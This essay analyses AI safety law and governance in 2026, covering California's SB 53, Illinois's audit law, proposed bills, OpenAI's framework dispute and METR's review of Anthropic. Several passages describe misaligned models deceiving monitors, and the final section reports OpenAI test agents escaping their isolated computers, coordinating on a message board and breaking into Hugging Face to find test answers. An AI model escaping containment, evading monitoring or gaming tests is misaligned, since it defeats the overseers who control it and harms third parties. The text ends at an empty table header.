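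Amodei also announced an experimental 14-day wait after training each model that "advances the frontier". During that time, Anthropic will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. He presented this as a small first step towards preventing AI from improving itself without human guidance. The wait is a process standard, like the two-week hacking test in the earlier bank example. If the company trained such a model every three months, the wait would take up about 15% of the time between models. It would slow research by less than that, because staff could keep using older models.

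The wait was not yet part of the policy when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, and version 3.4 was still the latest. More changes are likely, since Amodei hopes to formalise the voluntary steps over time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is also preparing a policy proposal on the speed of AI research. Amodei wants Congress to set minimum requirements for risk assessment, outside testing and the pace of development, and to let states go further in most areas. Such a law would also apply to Anthropic's competitors, so the company would no longer need to guess how careful they were before deciding its own commitments.

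## California's SB 53: a company held to its own written procedures

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers Anthropic and its main competitors. It passed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The law requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. These frameworks were previously voluntary, and the law still leaves most of their content to the developer.

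### Who the law covers

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

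The law addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A bank robbery with losses above $1 billion could meet this definition if a model carried it out on its own, but probably not if a thief directed the model through each step, because a human would be supervising it.

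### What developers must do

A safety framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, reduces the risk from models that cross them, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

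The developer must also "implement" and "comply with" what it has written. Massachusetts, by contrast, let factories ignore their plans for reducing toxic chemicals and kept those plans confidential. SB 53 is therefore a stricter form of management-based regulation, and outsiders can compare a developer's conduct with its published promises.

Before or when it releases a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk or whether it is following its framework. Good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

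Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include deaths or injuries from a loss of control over a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

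Employees may be the only people who can tell whether a company followed an internal procedure. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing safety staff who report a substantial danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can deal with it. Large developers must also give these staff a way to report concerns anonymously. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

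Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. In the earlier negligence example, a developer lost $40 million of sales to a faster rival because of a two-week delay, so a single fine would do little to deter it from skipping the test. However, SB 53 does not replace duties under other laws, so complying with it does not protect a developer from negligence claims.

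New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to publish safety frameworks. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The shorter deadline gives officials a better chance of responding while an incident is still under way, though the developer will know less about the incident when it reports.

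### Why the law sets no acceptable level of risk

The figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion define how severe an event must be to count as a catastrophe, but the law sets no maximum on how likely one may be. If one developer estimated the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in ten and another at one in a million, both could comply by covering the ten topics, following their frameworks and reporting honestly. The legislature acknowledged this limitation, writing that it intended to create more transparency and that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks.

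*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind this design. AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, but waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. It lets companies design their own precautions, because they have much of the expertise, and has government verify their claims. Coglianese and Lazer similarly argue for planning duties where the regulator knows neither the right method nor how to measure the result.

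That is a good reason not to put a number in the law in 2025, but a weaker reason not to make each developer state the level of risk it accepts. Those statements would have been useful evidence. The law requires developers to describe their thresholds for a model's abilities, but not how much risk they will accept once their safeguards are in place.

Verification is also the less developed half of "trust but verify". SB 53 does not provide for routine inspections or compulsory audits, though Illinois has since passed an audit requirement. California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries that the developers write themselves. The public cannot use the state's public records law to obtain these summaries or the incident reports, but from 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual report on incidents. Ziosi accepts that California will need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate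 models and to make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute about the law arose within six weeks of its taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the level at which a model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. OpenAI wrote in the release's safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level but could not rule it out. The model succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for its predecessor.

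OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires security controls and protection against misuse when a model has High capability in cybersecurity. For "large-scale internal deployment", it also requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving the people monitoring it. If such a model were also good at hacking, it might disable the company's controls.

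The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied this. OpenAI had already called the framework's wording "ambiguous" in its system card. It explained there that it meant to require the safeguards only when High hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

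The Midas Project's reading of the disputed line is more natural, because the line contains a condition about the scale of internal use but none about autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, interpreted the line the same way ten months before the dispute, though with the qualifier "probably". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

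OpenAI bases its reading on the neighbouring column, which describes the risks that the safeguards address. One is that a model could get around OpenAI's technical controls and undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. The framework links this risk to a model that also has long-range autonomy, again using the phrase "in conjunction with". If only highly autonomous models pose this risk, it makes sense to require the safeguards only for them.

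However, the framework also lists arguments OpenAI can use to show that it is protected against a misaligned model, including "Lack of Autonomous Capability". If the requirement applied only to models with long-range autonomy, OpenAI would almost never be able to use this argument. The entry makes more sense if a High rating triggers the requirement and OpenAI can then satisfy it by showing that the model cannot act autonomously. Under that reading, OpenAI would have had to make its case in a formal safeguards report for its internal Safety Advisory Group to assess, but under its own reading it did not need to write one.

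The framework's entry on long-range autonomy requires a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any tracked category, but does not make clear whether the model must also have long-range autonomy. OpenAI was therefore right that the document is ambiguous, but on balance the text better supports the Midas Project's reading.

OpenAI's position also depends on whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes. Its system card reports signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the simulated attacks, and US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. In OpenAI's favor, the security firm Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex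 solved none of the challenges in one test of multi-stage attacks, and the Safety Advisory Group agreed that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

OpenAI assumed the model had High hacking ability because it could not rule this out, but it did not assume long-range autonomy, which it could not measure well. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards under either reading.

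OpenAI nearly conceded that it did not have them. It had been monitoring its staff's use of its coding models for five months, but the system reviewed activity afterwards and could not block it. The company acknowledged that this monitoring would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report" on the risks of internal deployment.

If the attorney general sued, OpenAI's good faith could help it against a charge of making misleading statements, because SB 53 exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. The law has no such exemption for failing to follow a framework. It also has no rule for interpreting an unclear framework. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, which would help the state, but they are usually reluctant to penalise a company under an unclear rule. The state would also have to show that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legal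 framework under SB 53 at the time.

### What the attorney general did

In February, the attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors OpenAI's corporate restructuring, still described the alleged violation as something that "some have claimed".

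The office's later public actions concerned a different event. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). By the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation into the intrusion and served OpenAI with a subpoena, as his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

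California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

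### The incentive to promise less

Negligence law already gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, and SB 53 strengthens that reason by penalising broken promises directly. If two companies each test for one week, the one that promised two weeks has clearly broken the law, but the one that promised "appropriate" testing may not have. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, complained that SB 53 basically requires a company to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

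OpenAI responded to the ambiguity by saying that future versions of the Preparedness Framework would make its intended meaning more explicit. Adding the autonomy condition might be good policy, but it would also make a future release like GPT-5.3-Codex clearly compliant.

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is its official framework under SB 53 and a public summary for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI. OpenAI designed it to meet "baseline legal requirements". The company kept its separate Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law.

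SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its official framework, not for breaking every safety policy it publishes. The separation therefore gives OpenAI more freedom to depart from the Preparedness Framework without violating the duty to follow its official framework. The law still bars OpenAI from misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, so it would risk a violation if it falsely claimed to follow the Preparedness Framework.

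The two documents describe dangerous hacking abilities in nearly the same words, but they attach different duties to them.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Model that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, with the disputed condition about autonomy | Appropriate safeguards, with no specific requirement for misalignment |
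| Model that can attack many hardened critical systems by itself | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No specific duty to halt development |
| Models used only inside the company | Covers significant agents that advance the frontier | Covers internal use "in some cases", for risks from models getting around oversight |
| Outside testing | OpenAI will arrange it if it judges that a release warrants it and testers are available | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |

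Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a "watered-down" version of the older one. This criticism is fair for the most dangerous hacking abilities, where OpenAI kept the description but dropped the duty to halt development. It is less fair for outside testing, because the older promise already left the decision largely to OpenAI.

The newer framework is also broader in some ways. It covers harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, and has a separate category for loss of control. It applies to disasters that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in losses, whereas the Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

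OpenAI also promises in the newer document not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable" levels. This is an outcome standard that the company wrote for itself, and SB 53 makes it legally binding. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, using its own risk tiers and "holistic judgment", so the attorney general would find it hard to prove a breach.

OpenAI may also have innocent reasons for keeping two documents. California and the EU use definitions that differ from OpenAI's, and a single text written for regulators on two continents would be a poor guide for engineers. OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework is partly meant to advance the science of managing severe risks, which requires trying methods that may not work. OpenAI might drop its ambitious commitments if breaking them could bring a penalty, so keeping the Preparedness Framework outside the law's scope could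 preserve them. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes another sign that OpenAI is not simply trying to minimise its legal duties.

The company's later conduct gives some support to both explanations. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI paused some training and testing when its Astra model approached the "Critical" level for hacking, so the voluntary framework still affected its decisions. But on 18 August OpenAI announced that it would update the framework to specify safeguards for Critical models, and on 28 August it resumed its largest training run without having done so. By September, it had not revised the framework since April 2025, despite promising in February to clarify the disputed line.

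The evidence is too weak to show that OpenAI wrote the narrower document because it feared penalties. The dispute came three months before publication, which is consistent with that motive, but the company also needed a text that matched the new laws. Whatever the company's motive, its promise to halt development is now in the document that SB 53 does not directly enforce. The maximum fine is probably too small to explain much of this change by itself. A company may worry more about a public finding that it broke its own rules, which plaintiffs could use in a negligence case.

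SB 53 requires every large developer to follow its own written procedures, so competition can weaken those procedures much as it can lower industry custom. A company whose rivals promise less testing can reduce its own promised testing if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. This requirement gives employees, customers and officials a chance to object, which is better than letting the company skip the test quietly, but SB 53 gives them no power to reject the justification.

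The ten required topics set a minimum for what a developer's framework must cover. The attorney general can seek a penalty if a published framework does not comply with the law. For example, the attorney general could argue that OpenAI's limited coverage of internal use falls short, because SB 53 requires developers to address catastrophic risks from internal use in general. But a developer can satisfy the law by clearly describing a weak approach, and the attorney general cannot use SB 53 to make it adopt a stronger one.

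## Illinois's audit law: enforcing the same duty on every competitor

Under SB 53, California's attorney general must rely almost entirely on the developers' own summaries and whatever their employees report. On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, usually called SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the act made Illinois the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The bill had passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

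### What the auditors check

The audit duty applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Like California's law, SB 315 requires them to publish and follow a safety framework. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Audits begin a year later, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as a large developer. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the delay allows time to build auditing expertise, which is scarce.

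Law firms describe the subject of the audit differently. DLA Piper (2026) refers to audits of AI models, which suggests that someone will check whether the models are safe. Wilson Sonsini describes a narrower audit of compliance with the law's framework requirements, which appears to be more accurate.

In the bank example, the auditor would check that the developer's framework covered the required topics and that the developer had run the two-week hacking test it promised. If the model got into every practice network, the auditor could still report full compliance, unless the framework said what the developer must do after such a result. Cooley (2026) describes the law as a move from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they are "actually operating as intended", but a process that operates as intended can still end in the release of a dangerous model.

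The distinction is less clear when a developer's framework includes a promise about results. OpenAI, for instance, promises in its framework not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. An auditor checking that promise must either judge the risk independently or accept OpenAI's judgement. Accepting it takes less time and expertise, so many auditors will probably do that. Developers also have a reason to promise steps that an auditor can easily confirm.

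SB 315 sets rules for auditors' access to evidence and for reporting and publishing audit results. LegiScan's summary lists civil penalties for violations, but no power to block a release after a bad audit. Only the attorney general can seek the penalties, which Latham & Watkins put at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A robbed bank could not sue under SB 315, though it might use a published audit as evidence in a negligence case.

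The developer also hires its own auditor. An auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, even if it meets the law's requirements for independence and competence.

### When a duty holds under competition

A developer that skips a precaution saves its cost, *c*, and keeps the business it would have lost by being slower, *s*. But it also takes on a higher expected loss of its own, *h*, from accidents, lawsuits and damaged trust. Its net gain from skipping is *c* + *s* − *h*. If the chance of detection is *p* and the penalty is *F*, the duty holds when

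*p* × *F* > *c* + *s* − *h*.

Suppose the two-week test costs $10 million, the delay would send $30 million of business to a rival, and skipping the test would add $15 million to the developer's expected losses. Skipping it would therefore gain the developer $25 million. To deter that, the penalty must exceed $250 million if the chance of detection is 10%, or $50 million if the chance is 50%. An audit that raised the chance of detection from 10% to 50% would cut the necessary penalty by four-fifths.

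The same figures show why it matters that the duty binds every competitor. The table gives one developer's result, in millions of dollars, against a single rival, assuming the slower company loses the $30 million to the faster one.

| | Rival runs the test | Rival skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer runs the test | −10 | −40 |
| Developer skips the test | +15 | −15 |

Without a law, each company does $25 million better by skipping the test, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip it and lose $15 million each, although they would lose only $10 million each if both ran it. If both faced an expected penalty above $25 million for skipping the test, both would run it and be better off. If only one company faced that penalty, it would run the test while its competitor skipped it, and it would lose $40 million.

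Smaller penalties are enough to enforce cheaper precautions. If a step costs a developer $2 million, delays it enough to lose $5 million of business and saves it $1 million in expected losses, *p* × *F* must exceed $6 million. However, the two companies would have less reason to welcome this law. If both took the step, each would pay $2 million to avoid $1 million in expected losses. The step would be worthwhile only if it also saved other people, such as the bank's customers, more than $1 million per developer.

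### What a $1 million fine can enforce

A $1 million fine is far too small to make developers take either precaution, even if detection were certain, because the expected penalty would need to be $25 million for one and $6 million for the other. Raising the chance of detection from 10% to 50% would add only $400,000 to the expected penalty. At 50%, the fine by itself deters a developer only when skipping a step gains it less than $500,000. That might be enough to make a company keep records or file a report on time.

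The total penalty could be larger if a court counted many violations. With a 50% chance of detection, a court would have to count five violations ($13 million in total) to deter a company from skipping the cheaper precaution, and 18 ($52 million) to deter it from skipping the two-week test. A company that skipped one test would probably argue that it had committed one violation.

Publicity may matter more than the fine. If the developer lost $60 million in contracts because a published finding showed it had skipped its test, its total penalty would be $61 million, and a 50% chance of detection would be enough to make it run the test. This depends on customers treating the finding as a sign of danger rather than a lapse in paperwork. Liability can also help by increasing *h*. If courts treated a missing test as strong evidence of negligence, and this raised the developer's expected losses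 from $15 million to $45 million, the developer would run the test even without a fine.

Vague duties make a penalty less likely even when auditors see everything, because a breach is harder to prove. Under the formula, specific process duties are therefore better, provided the specified steps reduce the risk.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has shown what outsiders can learn when they examine more than compliance. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff worked at Anthropic to find out whether the company's research was accelerating. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they did the work of about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic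 let it use its models for free for the work.

Anthropic wrote in its August public risk report that AI was speeding up its work considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was a speedup of just under two times. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

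That difference matters because a doubled pace is part of Anthropic's own threshold for automated research. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". But METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

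A compliance audit would probably have missed the understatement, because Anthropic had published the report it promised and the public statement matched its central estimate. METR found the problem by comparing the statement with the evidence behind it. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had similarly criticized Anthropic's February report, arguing that its conclusion about automated research was inadequately supported. METR objected, among other things, that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and overly coarse questions.

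METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. Its main benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9, and other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. A law that required developers to stop at a factor of two would be hard to enforce with measurements this imprecise, because each side could find a defensible analysis that supported its position.

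### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

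Anthropic's reason for the redactions is credible, because describing how it sped up its research could help a rival do the same. But the redactions prevent other researchers from checking METR's conclusion. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged this drawback. Competition therefore limits how much voluntary reviewers can publish of what a company shows them.

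Anthropic also influenced what METR could investigate. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities. METR observed that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

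The terms had been stricter for a separate review in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed that review, though it made no redactions. For the November work, METR could at least tell readers that Anthropic had removed important evidence.

A legal duty could stop developers from setting these terms. It could guarantee access and let officials read the evidence in confidence, which would protect a company's secrets from its rivals. SB 315 has some of the necessary provisions, including rules on auditors' access and exemptions from the state's public records law. But they apply to an audit of compliance, which addresses a narrower question than METR's.

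### Approval before release

A government could instead require companies to get an agency's approval before releasing a model, as the United States does with new drugs. This would be much easier to enforce, because the chance of detecting an unapproved release is close to 100% and losing a major model's sales would cost far more than $25 million. A company could not gain a lead by skipping the hacking test if the agency refused to approve models without it. The developer would also have to persuade the agency to approve the model before anyone was hurt, whereas under SB 315 the attorney general has to prove a violation afterwards.

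An agency's approval is only as reliable as its evidence. Drug regulators can use trials that measure what happens to patients, but no trial can measure a one-in-a-thousand chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe. Developers could train their models to pass a fixed set of tests, much as Volkswagen designed its diesel cars to pass emissions tests, and few officials would have the expertise to judge a developer's own safety argument.

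Frequent updates are another difficulty. If a review took three months and the developer changed its model every month, the agency would have to approve changes it had not examined or make users wait for improvements, including security fixes. It could limit reviews to major updates, but Michael Lines blames his dependence on GPT-4o partly on changes that came in updates after its release.

Approval before release would also come too late to address risks from using a model inside the company. Brinsa points out that a model can help build its successor before the public knows the model exists. A developer could use such a model for months to speed up its research without releasing it or seeking approval. An agency could also require approval before internal use, but unauthorised use inside a company is much harder to detect than a public release.

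### California's AB 1

On 7 December 2026, California legislators introduced two bills that would bind competitors in different ways. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would strengthen SB 53. According to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), developers would have to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk both before using them internally and before releasing them. Developers would make these assessments themselves, so the duty is weaker than a requirement to get approval.

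The state would also assign evaluators to work inside large developers. A developer could not choose a lenient evaluator, and the evaluators' continuous presence should make violations easier to detect than a yearly audit would. They would still depend on the company's staff for explanations. METR's experience suggests that the company might also offer them jobs, so AB 1 would need rules about such offers.

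AB 1 defines a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. This could include a company with little revenue, which SB 315 would exempt from audits. AB 1 would also let California's Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders, for example to contain a serious incident, so the state could respond to an immediate danger without relying on a fine.

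### California's SB 27

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would limit the pace of research directly. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) describes two main limits, which would start on 1 April 2027 and apply to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research. One would cap the share of computing power that a developer uses for that research. The other would make developers wait after each change to a frontier model before using it to automate research, though they could sell the model in the meantime. Anthropic has promised a similar wait of 14 days, but SB 27 would impose one on its rivals too.

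The bill does not yet specify the cap or the length of the wait. Neither limit would define how dangerous a model may be, so a developer could obey both and still release an unsafe model, only more slowly. But starting in July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could add other limits. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *RTFB* that these might include absolute limits on how far models' capabilities advance, which would be closer to an outcome standard.

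A developer can offset a percentage cap on research by buying more computers. Suppose a company uses 60 of its 100 units of computing power for research, and the state caps research at 40%. The company must cut its research to 40 units, but if it later expands to 150 units in total, it can go back to 60. The cap would also constrain a company with few customers more than one that uses most of its computers to serve customers. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon supports other parts of SB 27 but has reservations about caps of this kind, according to Mowshowitz.

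Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 and have advised one of its sponsors, but they found several ways around it. The cap and the wait cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, so a company could do its research with smaller ones. They think a new model just below the limit may already outperform a larger one that is several months old. A developer could also let a start-up use its models for the research and then benefit from the results.

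Penalties under SB 27 could be much larger than under SB 315. For each day of a violation, the state could seek $1 million or a percentage of the company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever was greater. The bill leaves the percentage blank. If legislators chose 0.1%, a company with $50 billion in revenue could owe $50 million a day. Ten days of illegal research would carry a $500 million penalty, and even a 10% chance of detection would make the expected penalty $50 million. That would be enough to enforce the two-week test, but a limit on all frontier research could put business worth many times more at stake.

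Detection is the greater problem at first. Independent verification of how developers allocate their computing power would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then, the regulator would have no power to audit developers, so a careful developer would have to trust figures that its rivals had calculated by methods they chose themselves.

Some employees of AI companies have nevertheless welcomed the bills, including people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind whom Mowshowitz lists as supporters and who were speaking for themselves. The bills' main restrictions fall only on frontier developers, which weakens the frequent criticism that strict rules protect leading companies from new competitors. The employees' support makes sense if they would accept a slower pace provided their rivals slowed down too.

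### Agreements among companies

Developers could try to solve the collective action problem themselves by agreeing to run the same tests or wait the same number of weeks. In a 12 September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Chan and Huamani report that he also wanted outside evaluators to work inside the leading companies, and that Sam Altman supported giving evaluators access similar to employees'. Such access could let each company check that the others were keeping an agreement.

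But American antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors, and a joint decision to delay better products could look like a joint decision to limit supply. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to an Associated Press report that month, the subscribers considered the executives' public support for a slowdown an illegal agreement. They will have to prove that an agreement existed, since companies may reach the same view independently and say so in public. Still, the subscribers have a real interest at stake, because a slowdown would mean paying for a service that improved more slowly.

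Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering talks about safety, while Altman thought safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust*, published by the US Chamber of Commerce in November 2026, most of the experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for companies to share a method for testing hacking ability, but it would probably help less with an agreement on release dates, which affects competition much more directly.

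Even with a waiver, an agreement would need a penalty for breaking it. In the two-company example, a developer that secretly broke the agreement would gain $25 million, and its rival could respond only by abandoning the agreement or suing under a contract. The threat of abandonment may work when companies expect to deal with each other for years, but it works less well if one of them believes a lead of a few months could be decisive. A law can impose that penalty, and it also avoids most of the antitrust problem because each company is obeying the state instead of making a deal with its competitors.

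### Foreign rivals and open-weight models

SB 315 reaches beyond companies based in Illinois. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the state laws can cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state. A California company could avoid the audit by not serving people in Illinois, but it would lose a large market to escape a fairly modest duty.

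The law would be harder to enforce against a foreign company with no staff or assets in the United States. Suppose the law could not reach such a company, and it took half of the $30 million in business that each American company would lose through a two-week delay. If all the American companies ran the test, each would pay $10 million for it and lose $15 million of business abroad, or $25 million in total. If they all skipped it, each would lose only $15 million. The law would therefore leave each company $10 million worse off, instead of $5 million better off as it would without the foreign rival. The companies would then have a reason to oppose the law, even though the test might still be worthwhile for the public.

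Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights for free, so they may earn less than $500 million and avoid the audit. AB 1's spending threshold would include more of these developers. But once people have downloaded a model, they can run it on their own computers and remove its safeguards, and no later audit or emergency order can bring the copies back. A duty on the developer can prevent this harm only if the developer has to act before releasing the weights.

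### Federal law and the states

Congress could bind every American developer at once and could also override the states' rules. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as the text for one part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. The bill would require annual independent audits of developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online explanation of the bill. A higher tier of about five companies would also have to hire a licensed organisation to assess them continuously.

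Like the state laws, the federal bill relies on management-based regulation. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a safety framework as documented "technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risks. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that states could still regulate how companies deploy AI, but not how they develop it.

Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the draft Great American AI Act would, for three years after enactment, override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. SB 27's limits on research would clearly fall within its scope. The effect on SB 315 is less certain, because its frameworks cover both how a company develops models and how it releases them. Nobody had formally introduced the full draft by early December. The FRONTIER Act will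 lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new session begins on 3 January 2027, though its sponsors could introduce it again.

Illinois has already prepared for a federal law at least as strict as its own SB 315. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the state must identify equivalent federal rules on audits, incident reports and catastrophic risk. A developer that followed those rules could then satisfy the corresponding parts of SB 315 without paying for two audits of the same work.

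If Congress pre-empted, or overrode, state law without requiring the audits, developers would no longer have to satisfy conflicting state rules, but they would also lose the assurance that their American rivals owed the same duties. A careful company might then prefer the Illinois law, despite its small fines, to a national rule that let its competitors skip the audits.

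## The Hugging Face intrusion: what the required procedures covered and missed

SB 53 had been in force for just over six months when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had already published its framework under the law, and it tested its models and kept detailed logs. The intrusion is therefore some evidence about whether process duties prevent harm, although the damage was far smaller than what SB 53 defines as a catastrophe.

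### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their usual safeguards to see their full abilities and confined them to isolated computers without direct internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around these controls, exchanged messages on an improvised message board and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

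| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
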